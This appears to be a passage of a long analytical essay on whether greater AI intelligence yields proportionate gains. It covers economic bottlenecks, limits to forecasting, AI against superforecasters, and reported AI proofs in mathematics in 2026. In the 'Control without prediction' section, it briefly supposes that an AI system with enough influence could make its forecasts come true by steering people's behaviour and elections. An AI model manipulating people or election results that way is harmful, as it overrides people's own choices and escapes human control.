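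The list of tasks is also fixed, although research methods change constantly. This can bias the results in either direction. New tools create new work for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall, in a commentary that Jones cites, observes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people still did a large share of the important work. AI could also create new work, for example by producing so many hypotheses that checking them becomes a major task.

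But better tools can also make old tasks unnecessary. An engineer who can simulate the airflow around a wing accurately needs fewer wind tunnel tests, even if each test takes as long as before. Amdahl's law correctly limits how much faster a fixed job can be done, but in 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with more powerful computers usually attempt bigger problems instead of merely finishing the old ones sooner, so the slow part of the job need not grow with the rest. If intelligence can change the job, the limit on the fixed job is a measure of how much it would gain by doing so. A bottleneck that holds a field to a quarter of its possible speed is therefore an obvious target for a system that can find a way around it.

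### From research to the wider economy

Faster research doesn't bring equally fast economic growth, because the economy has bottlenecks of its own. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". Slow tasks limit how quickly laboratories make discoveries, even when other tasks speed up, and slow-improving industries then limit how quickly those discoveries raise the standard of living, even when other industries improve fast.

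As an industry gets better at making something, it tends to account for less of the economy, so further improvements can add less. A combine harvester does the work of many labourers, so grain is cheap and people spend a small part of their income on it. A restaurant still needs cooks and waiters, much as it did fifty years ago, and people now spend more on meals out than on computers. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. Jones estimates that the number of calculations a dollar buys has risen by a factor of about 10^17, while productivity across the economy has risen about threefold.

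AI that only speeds up research may therefore leave out most of what people pay for. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* accepts that complete automation of research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, a historic change. But it argues that the larger gains will come from using AI across all kinds of work. This applies the earlier argument for breadth to industries instead of research tasks.

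In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out how different degrees of automation would affect the US economy by 2030. In the mildest of their three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. This figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it follows from their assumptions about AI's abilities and adoption.

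Even a low limit can matter a lot if the gain lasts. Productivity in the United States has long grown by about 1.8% a year. Multiplying that rate by 1.44, the smallest of the limits above, gives 2.6%. Over 150 years, growth of 2.6% would make people nearly 50 times as rich, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%. Jones suggests calling such a change "economically meaningful AI", to distinguish it from the tenfold acceleration that some developers expect.

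### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu place the main bottleneck in the physical sector of the economy. They divide the whole economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, rather than dividing research into tasks. Intelligence work is anything that people could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they require a lot of thought, because somebody has to be there. A factory needs machines and somebody or something to control them. Better control can reduce waste and breakdowns, but it can't improve anything further once the machines are running at their physical limit, which Kording and Marinescu call "intelligence saturation".

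Whether a bottleneck caps output depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose physical work becomes 1% more expensive relative to intelligence work. If firms then use 0.6% less physical work relative to intelligence work, the elasticity is 0.6. When the elasticity is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and output has a ceiling as long as the amount of physical work stays fixed. At 1 or more there is no ceiling, and above 1 the inputs are substitutes.

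Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6. No one has measured the figure for physical and intelligence work, so they borrow it from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing. They set the physical sector's weight in output at 0.2, partly to illustrate an interesting path for wages. The table shows the total output their formula gives if the physical input stays at 1 while the intelligence input grows. The other two columns use elasticities of about 0.91, the highest value below 1 that they test, and 1.33, their value for substitutes.

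| Intelligence input | Output, elasticity 0.6 | Output, elasticity 0.91 | Output, elasticity 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 33 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 163 | 487 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.2 | about 9,300 | about 423,000 |
| Infinite | 11.2 | about 9.8 million | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.6, output levels off quickly as intelligence grows, and a thousandfold increase in intelligence brings it to within a tenth of its ceiling. With an elasticity of 1.33, each extra unit of intelligence still adds less than the one before, but the gain per unit settles at about 0.4, so output has no ceiling.

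In the middle column, physical and intelligence work are still complements, so the gains from intelligence level off, but only when output is nearly ten million times as high. A ceiling that high would make little practical difference. Everyone accepts that the economy needs both kinds of work. The dispute is over how strongly they depend on each other, and an elasticity estimated for factories can't settle that. The weight of the physical sector matters too. With an elasticity of 0.6, a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.2 lowers the ceiling from about 11 to about 5, and a weight of 0.1 raises it to about 32.

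Kording and Marinescu support their choice with the history of information technology. Computers and networks greatly increased the economy's capacity to process information, but even in the 1990s and 2000s, when their effect was greatest, they added at most one percentage point to annual growth. This fits an elasticity below 1, but those computers could do only a limited range of intelligence work, so the bottleneck may have been the thinking people still had to do rather than the physical sector.

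### When intelligence replaces physical work

An elasticity of substitution reflects the technology of a particular period, and inventions can change it. For example, a video call can replace a flight, and a reliable simulation can replace a crash test. Kording and Marinescu accept that AI could raise output without limit if technology keeps turning physical tasks into virtual ones. They say people who expect explosive growth have to defend that assumption.

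AI could also weaken the bottleneck by expanding the physical sector, especially through better robots, but Kording and Marinescu are sceptical. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. That decline is slowing, while the price of a given AI task has been halving about every six months. They infer that intelligence will be abundant long before physical labour is.

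Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a personal blog post, takes the opposite view. It attributes the slow progress of robots mainly to fairly ordinary hardware engineering problems, and notes that better software is already making up for some hardware limits. It predicts that after 2030 most remaining bottlenecks will be things like energy supply rather than human labour.

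Past robot prices are weak evidence against this, because they reflect the work of human engineers, and more capable AI could speed up that work. But somebody would still have to build the factories, which would need materials, power and permits. Even if intelligence can eventually replace most physical work, the ceilings in these models still apply until the factories are built.

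## Are there problems that no amount of intelligence can improve on?

More robots and factories would ease the economy's bottlenecks, but they would not remove the limits on some problems, such as predicting a fair coin toss. Extra intelligence adds nothing once a solver has found the best answer that the available information allows, or the best that any feasible computer could reach. People who doubt that superhuman AI would achieve much often argue that chance, chaos or computational complexity sets such a limit.

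### Irreducible uncertainty

Irreducible uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that remains after a forecaster has used all the available information perfectly. Information theory measures it in bits. The entropy of an outcome, H, is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of all the possible results. It is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and zero for a certainty. If Y is the outcome and X is what the forecaster knows, the irreducible uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the average entropy of Y that remains once the forecaster knows X. The mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the most anyone can learn about Y from X alone.

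Suppose someone flips a fair coin 100 times and then makes a trick coin whose chance of heads equals the share of heads in those flips, so 60 heads would give a 60% chance. Before seeing the flips, a forecaster has 1 bit of uncertainty about how the trick coin will land. Seeing them removes only about 0.007 bits on average, because the share of heads is usually between 40% and 60%, and even a 60% coin has an entropy of 0.97 bits. An infinitely intelligent forecaster who had seen the flips would predict the trick coin correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

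Predictive efficiency compares this gain with how much the forecaster must know to achieve it. Only the number of heads matters, not the order of the flips, and that number has an entropy of about 4.4 bits. The efficiency is therefore about 0.0017, so the forecaster needs roughly 600 bits of relevant knowledge for each bit of prediction. Someone who ignores the flips and always says 50% is already almost as accurate as possible. Long-range political forecasting may be similar, if experts must learn a lot of history to improve their forecasts slightly, but nobody has measured its efficiency.

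Even when outcomes can't be predicted much better than chance, predicting them can sometimes be very profitable. A gambler who could bet on one such trick coin after another at even odds, staking the right fraction of their money each time, would double it about every 140 bets in the long run.

Irreducible uncertainty also depends on the information available, as well as on the event. Filming the trick coin in the air with a high-speed camera would reduce the uncertainty about how it lands. A computer's pseudo-random numbers look like coin flips, but anyone who works out the number the program started from can predict all of them. So when the best experts fail to predict something, that doesn't prove it's due to chance.

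### Chaos

A chaotic system follows definite laws, but small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every D days. If it starts at e, and the forecast becomes useless once it reaches E, the forecast stays useful for

T = D × log₂(E/e) days.

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the useful forecast by 2 × log₂ 10, or about 6.6 days. The next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days. To extend a useful forecast from 10 days to six months, meteorologists would need measurements about 4 × 10²⁵ times as precise.

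Returns to precision therefore diminish steeply. This formula puts no limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, but there may be one in the real atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large weather systems, so ever finer measurements would extend forecasts by less and less.

More intelligent forecasters could design better instruments, combine the readings more skilfully and correct mistakes in their model of the atmosphere. But if the model were already perfect, thinking harder about the same readings would not slow the growth of errors in the forecast.

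AI has made weather forecasting faster and in many respects more accurate. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, was trained on decades of weather records instead of solving the equations of physics, and it can produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute. But such models start from much the same measurements as conventional ones, and they still cannot forecast a particular day's weather months ahead.

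The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that six-day forecasts are much better than they were in 1990, and that forecasters can predict some broad features of the climate six months ahead, such as a strong El Niño. He accepts that there is a limit to prediction, but thinks it could be close to today's best performance or extremely far beyond it. The limit probably differs from question to question, since a season's average can be predicted much further ahead than its details.

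### Computational complexity

Even when a problem has a definite answer and the solver has all the necessary data, finding the answer can take too much computing. Suppose a driver must choose which of n parcels to load into a van. Each parcel is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ combinations, and every extra parcel doubles the number to check. Thirty parcels give about a billion combinations, and 300 give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The table shows how much a thousandfold increase in computing power helps when the work grows at different rates.

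| Work needed for a problem of size n | Largest solvable problem after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 1,000 times as large |
| Proportional to n² | 32 times as large |
| Proportional to n³ | 10 times as large |
| Proportional to 2ⁿ | 10 items larger |

The writer Ramez Naam, quoted by Gwern, argues that the difficulty of most interesting real-world problems grows faster than in the first row. Chemists began simulating molecules on computers in the 1950s, and the simulations are still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times as much computing. If most useful problems are like this, a far more capable machine would solve only slightly larger ones than people can, and might gain only slightly from doing so.

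Gwern replies that this argument is logically valid but that almost all of its premises are doubtful. One such premise is that useful problems are as hard as the theory implies. The theory usually concerns the worst possible cases and a guaranteed perfect answer, and practical problems seldom require either. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. No known method is fast in every case, but programs have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, other programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Removing that last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computing and would make little difference to a delivery company.

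People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a human worker at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always read its location from them.

Gwern's other main reply is that complexity theory describes how quickly the work grows but leaves out constant factors, such as how long each step takes. Better code and specialised chips can make one system thousands of times as fast as another, even when the work grows at the same rate for both. In the table, a thousandfold advantage is very useful when the work grows as n² but nearly useless when it grows as 2ⁿ, so a solver facing exponential growth still has to find a shortcut or accept an approximate answer.

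The same growth also limits human brains. Gwern reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that a machine could surpass people without solving every hard problem, because it would only need better imperfect shortcuts than ours. Chess and Go are hard in this sense, and machines play both far better than any person.

Some problems are hard in typical cases too, and cryptographers use such problems to protect messages. But an attacker may not need to solve them. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency has avoided doing so, including stealing keys, tampering with computers in the post and exploiting software bugs.

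### Are people already close to the optimum?

A ceiling on intelligence matters little if people are still far below it. In a series of posts in March 2026, François Chollet compared intelligence to a ball that can only get so round. His comparison is partly a claim that people are not far below the ceiling, and it combines several premises, some much stronger than others.

Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio". As *The Difference Between Knowing More and Being Smarter* explains, he defined it in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills from limited experience and prior knowledge. On this definition, an IQ of 10,000 makes no more sense than an engine with 10,000% efficiency. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, calls Chollet's position "mostly wrong" but agrees that intelligence is not a single quantity like height. Still, the definition doesn't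 limit what machines can do, just as the upper bound on engine efficiency didn't stop engineers from building more powerful engines.

Chollet next assumes that the ratio has a maximum. This is reasonable, because no learner can extract more information from its experience than the experience contains. But we can't infer how high the maximum is just from the fact that it exists.

Chollet's argument depends on able people already being near this limit. He concedes that individuals are not quite there, but he offers no measurement in these posts. Julian Stanley's summer schools provide a rough measurement. The most able pupils there learned at least twice as fast as others who were themselves far above average. Class time is an imperfect measure of experience, but the comparison suggests that the slower group turned experience into skill at no more than half the possible rate. The brains of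 the fastest learners also evolved under constraints that machines don't share, such as the width of the birth canal and the body's limited energy supply.

Chollet also assumes that improvements near the maximum are marginal, but whether they are depends on the task. Raising a reasoner's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step makes little difference to a single step, but it lets the reasoner complete about 690 steps, instead of about 69, before the chance of a mistake reaches one half. The gain is large in a long proof and negligible in a short errand. Chollet's argument best fits tasks like recommending a film or a place for lunch, at which Noahpinion suggests AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person.

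He accepts that machines will also have greater speed, unlimited memory and perfect recall, but his last premise is that people can get most of these benefits from external tools. Noahpinion objects that people who work together can use only patterns that one person can grasp and explain to another. Researchers never found simple laws of human conversation, but language models learned to converse without them. Noahpinion calls the patterns these models learned "cloud laws" and speculates that economies and plasmas may also follow such laws. If so, some of what experts now treat as chance is a pattern too diffuse for a human mind to grasp. Language is the only established example Noahpinion gives, so the objection is a reason to doubt the ceiling but not evidence that there isn't one.

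### AI against expert forecasters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable claim. They think chance causes most of the remaining error in many fields, and that people already perform close to the limit it sets. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams and have simple software. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) disagrees with them in general but calls this prediction "a great test case".

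The strongest human forecasters include "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with unusually accurate records. The benchmark ForecastBench compares them with AI on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that superforecasters score 68.9 and the best specialised AI system 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and general-purpose language models score just over 61.

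*AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. By July 2026 several systems had reached that level, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024 and the machines answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving machines are being compared with a fixed human score. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company and has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, forecasters add that many questions concern weather, sport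 or finance, where machines may benefit more from access to data than from better judgement.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which a team of 10 professional forecasters and a team of the 10 best AI bots answer the same questions over the same period. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

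| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in the summer of 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove the teams were equally good. In the spring contest, which Metaculus scored on 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from a human lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

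Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with trained forecasters without clearly passing them. But the results up to the summer of 2026 don't confirm their explanation that chance leaves almost no room for improvement, because the bots may just be passing through the human level on their way up. If the explanation is right, the bots' scores should now level off, and if the bots are still improving, they should soon win by a clear margin. Astral Codex Ten expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

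Some evidence suggests that forecasters can still improve. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 elections by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). Superforecasters scored 0.086 and the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101, so the market had not reached the limit of what was predictable. This is weak evidence, however, because all 16 races took place on one day and a national swing can affect all of them. The comparison also included no AI system.

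Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that frontier language models added almost no information to the price in a busy prediction market. Newer models did no better. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters added far more. This suggests that the models missed some usable information, and that a forecaster can score well largely by staying close to the market price.

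How the bots caught up also casts doubt on the idea that human forecasters had reached the limit. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One bot read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, now thinks that people often relied on judgement because a proper analysis would have taken too long. In such cases, they were held back by a lack of time rather than by chance.

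*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving, that year, one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. By November it had solved one. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, but forecasters could in principle learn to correct an error they keep making in the same direction.

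### Control without prediction

An agent that can't predict an outcome may still be able to bring it about. Gwern quotes a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." The sensitivity that magnifies errors in a chaotic system also magnifies small, well-chosen corrections. Nobody can predict which way a broomstick balanced on a palm will be leaning in a minute, but a person can keep it upright by moving their hand. If errors double every two days, someone who corrects them daily needs a good forecast for only the next day, during which the errors grow by a factor of about 1.4.

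Control also requires a means of acting on the system. No one has a machine that can control the atmosphere, so people build storm shelters. People can also limit the harm from chance events without predicting them. An insurer can't tell which house will burn down, but it can spread the cost over thousands of houses. A vaccine that worked against every strain of flu would make it unnecessary to predict which strain will circulate next winter. And an engineer who can't calculate how a complicated structure will behave can often build a simpler one.

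Human behaviour can also be controlled. Harford quotes the writer Carissa Véliz, who warns that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. A government or an AI system with enough influence could make its own forecasts come true, so a limit on how well it can predict elections doesn't necessarily limit its ability to change their results. But other people have their own plans and may resist.

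Steering doesn't help answer questions about things that have already happened or that nobody can change. Gwern cites Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who observed that we may know the past but cannot control it. An archaeologist can't influence what happened in a city whose records burned, and a physicist can't choose the mass of a particle. Extra intelligence helps them only if they can use it to find better evidence or to learn more from the evidence they already have.

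## What has AI's growing ability achieved in pure mathematics?

Pure mathematics is the clearest test of the returns to intelligence, because few other things limit its progress. Mathematicians don't run experiments or wait for clinical trials. If extra intelligence brought little progress even in mathematics, we could hardly expect it to bring much in biology.

Computers can also check the results. Lean, which dates from 2013, is a programming language for proofs in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that Lean spares mathematicians much repeated manual checking. Language models tend to bridge gaps in a proof with plausible-sounding filler, as Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, says in Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026).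 Lean rejects filler, so an AI system can discard its bad attempts without a person checking them.

In a newspaper column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) argues that AI has done best where it has plenty of training data, rapid feedback and clear right answers, and that intelligence is worth less in the remaining fields. If so, AI's results in mathematics are close to the most that a given level of ability can achieve in any field, rather than what it typically achieves.

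### From school problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, more than twice the average score of the contestants in Agarwal and Gaule's study. But Olympiad problems are meant for teenagers to solve in a few hours, and the people who set them already know the answers.

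A year later, AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture concerns maps, which are rules that use polynomials to turn one point into another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that a map has a polynomial inverse whenever this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (x, y) to (x − y², y).

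On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample from the company's model Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is a map whose determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three points to the same place, so no map can reverse it. The decisive step was finding the example, which is far easier to check than to discover. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, and the model worked on it during the football World Cup final, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

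The Navier–Stokes problem required a longer argument. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether a smooth flow must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official rules allow a smooth outside force on the fluid. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that such a force can make the flow break down. Mukunda reports that the proof took 88 hours.

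That figure leaves out the time people spent on earlier work that the proof relied on. According to Scientific American, the proof used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival proof, and a heated dispute over credit followed. In November they announced a stronger result.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. A simple formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. Leaving aside smaller factors, the error grows like x^Θ, where Θ (theta) depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis is that Θ is 1/2, the lowest possible value. For x = 10²⁰, that means an error of around 10¹⁰, whereas a Θ of 0.9 would allow errors of around 10¹⁸.

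In August 2026, Anthropic employees asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that after a first run failed, they told it to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and produced 31 million tokens, or very roughly 23 million words. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it improved a decades-old result about the zeta function, an improvement Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

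The solution came three months later. By October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that Θ is less than 1. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, so the last stage took about six weeks.

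The decisive step was to adapt an old argument to whole numbers. Mathematicians had already proved a similar hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One version of the proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on how many times over a function vanishes at a point. For example, (x − 1)³ vanishes three times over at x = 1, and differentiating it reveals this. Whole numbers can't be differentiated in the ordinary way, so the argument seemed to have no counterpart for them. Alpöge and Claude built a substitute for differentiation from a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To handle primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X links long, an idea that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

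How much credit Claude deserves is a matter of judgement. Alpöge wrote that he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician steered the process for months, and doubts that current AI could have succeeded alone.

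Another result in number theory followed on 2 December. In some number systems, numbers can factorise in more than one way. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture predicts how often each possible class group occurs. Radar Digital (2026) reports that a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 proved one case of the conjecture. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems.

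People chose the problem in each of these cases, and in several they also supplied the method or direction. The results therefore measure the return to AI ability combined with expert guidance, and are weaker evidence of what the same models could do alone.

### How often does AI fail?

Companies choose which results to announce, so we can't work out the success rate from a list of famous successes. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October. The success rate would be about 71% if the models had attempted 1,000 problems, but under 1% if they had attempted 100,000.

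First Proof, a test run by a team of leading mathematicians, records failures as well as successes. Its second round, in June 2026, had ten research problems from a wide range of subjects. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven, while OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The scores are ranges because the graders accepted proofs with small, fixable flaws, and some answers were borderline.

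With only ten problems, the best score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The test also understated what the leading companies could do, because it admitted only publicly available models, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to take part. In the February pilot, the companies' internal systems had done much better than their public ones. The right answers also came with so much wrong output that experts had to spend two days sorting one from the other.

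The Millennium problems offer another way to measure AI's success rate, because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose all seven in 2000, long before anyone could have selected them to suit AI. Grigori Perelman solved one without AI, and AI helped to solve two of the remaining six within three months. Yam News (2026) reports that P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem were still open in late November.

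This eases the worry that AI solves only the famous problems that happen to be easy for machines. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that this worry was reasonable until November but that the Riemann hypothesis defeats it, because people had so often named that problem in advance as a warning sign. He is right that nobody chose it after seeing the result. But people had named P versus NP in advance too, so the record is still consistent with some famous problems suiting AI much better than others.

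### Better models or more computing?

AI went from Olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months. This looks like rising returns to intelligence, but AI may instead have crossed a threshold of reliability, or companies may have used more computing on each problem.

A threshold can arise because one mistake can ruin a long proof. The table gives the chance of completing a proof without a mistake, assuming mistakes are independent and the system never corrects them.

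| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With a 1,000-step proof, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% turns a hopeless task into one with a fair chance of success. Raising it to 99.99% makes success likely, and further improvement adds little. Returns on a single problem therefore rise steeply and then fall. But a field contains problems of many lengths, and each tenfold cut in the error rate brings proofs ten times as long within reach. Progress across the field could be steady even if every problem were solved suddenly.

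More computing can have a similar effect. A model with only a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and Lean can pick out the valid proof. The model is more likely than not to solve a problem that it would almost always fail in a single attempt, even though it has become no more intelligent.

Direct evidence shows that effort matters. In August the same version of Claude got further on its second attempt, when it had more encouragement and 60 copies to coordinate. In First Proof, the winning system, IMProofBench, used the same ChatGPT model as OpenAI's entry but could consult other models when it got stuck, and it solved about two more problems. Howlett reports that AI succeeded on one problem with a strategy the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Still, effort doesn't always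 produce new ideas. AI-assisted searches have set new records for elliptic curves, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the searches rely on a technique a person pioneered in 2006.

Effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI and Google already had large computing budgets and good reason to want the publicity in 2025, yet their models solved nothing comparable. AI proofs also suddenly became much longer. In July 2026 Buzzard thought that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, and four months later the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. We would expect this if reliability had crossed a threshold, although better ways of organising teams of AI agents may have contributed as much as better models.

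The case for rising returns is weaker. One result can supply the tools for the next, as OpenAI's October result did for the Riemann proof, and each advance would then speed up later ones. But the rapid growth in the number of announcements is weak evidence of rising returns, because it also reflects how much companies spent and when they chose to publish.

An experiment could separate the three explanations. Mathematicians would choose several hundred open problems in advance and give them all to successive models, each with several computing budgets. If effort is the explanation, an older model given more computing should nearly catch up with a newer one. If there is a threshold, the older model should keep failing at the longer problems even with a hundred times the budget, while the newer model often solves them with a small budget. If returns are rising, each generation should improve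 on the last by more than the previous generation did, given the same budget. Even then, the result would depend on how we measured the steps in ability between generations.

### Are solved problems the same as progress?

In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), by Terence Tao and colleagues, accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that the companies' push to solve them harms mathematics.

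Proving hard theorems used to be a good proxy for understanding, because people had to learn a good deal to find a proof and could then teach it to others. An AI can produce a proof without anyone gaining that understanding. Mathew told Roytburg that he could check that the Jacobian counterexample was correct, but that it would be nice "to be able to tell a story" about it. Buzzard says that understanding something means fitting it in your brain so well that you could work it out again from the idea. If someone told him that 131 × 137 was four million, he would know without a calculator that it was wrong, because the product of two odd numbers can't be even.

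The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is real progress even if nobody understands it. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers and books had worked out what would follow if it were true. The proof made those consequences certain at once. But Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to know whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

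De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from, so by their definition AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis. They are right that something valuable is missing, but the hypothesis is true whatever we call the argument for it, and other mathematicians can rely on it in their own work.

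An AI proof can also lead to understanding, in some cases within weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had unpacked that proof by 19 October, unlike other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

### Are people now the bottleneck?

Tao predicts that mathematics will move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". If proofs become plentiful, the speed of the field will depend on the remaining work, such as checking, reading and choosing questions. If finding and checking proofs takes 60% of mathematicians' time, then by Amdahl's law, instant proofs would make their work at most 2.5 times as fast.

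Checking is the easiest of these tasks to automate. Peer review of a conventional proof can take six months or more. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof the day after he released it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the correct statement and that several independent programs accepted every step. One of those programs took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

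Translating proofs into Lean used to be slow, but AI now does much of that too. In August 2026, Claude produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. Mathematicians must still check that the formal statement means what they intend. That was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It will be harder for theories that need new definitions.

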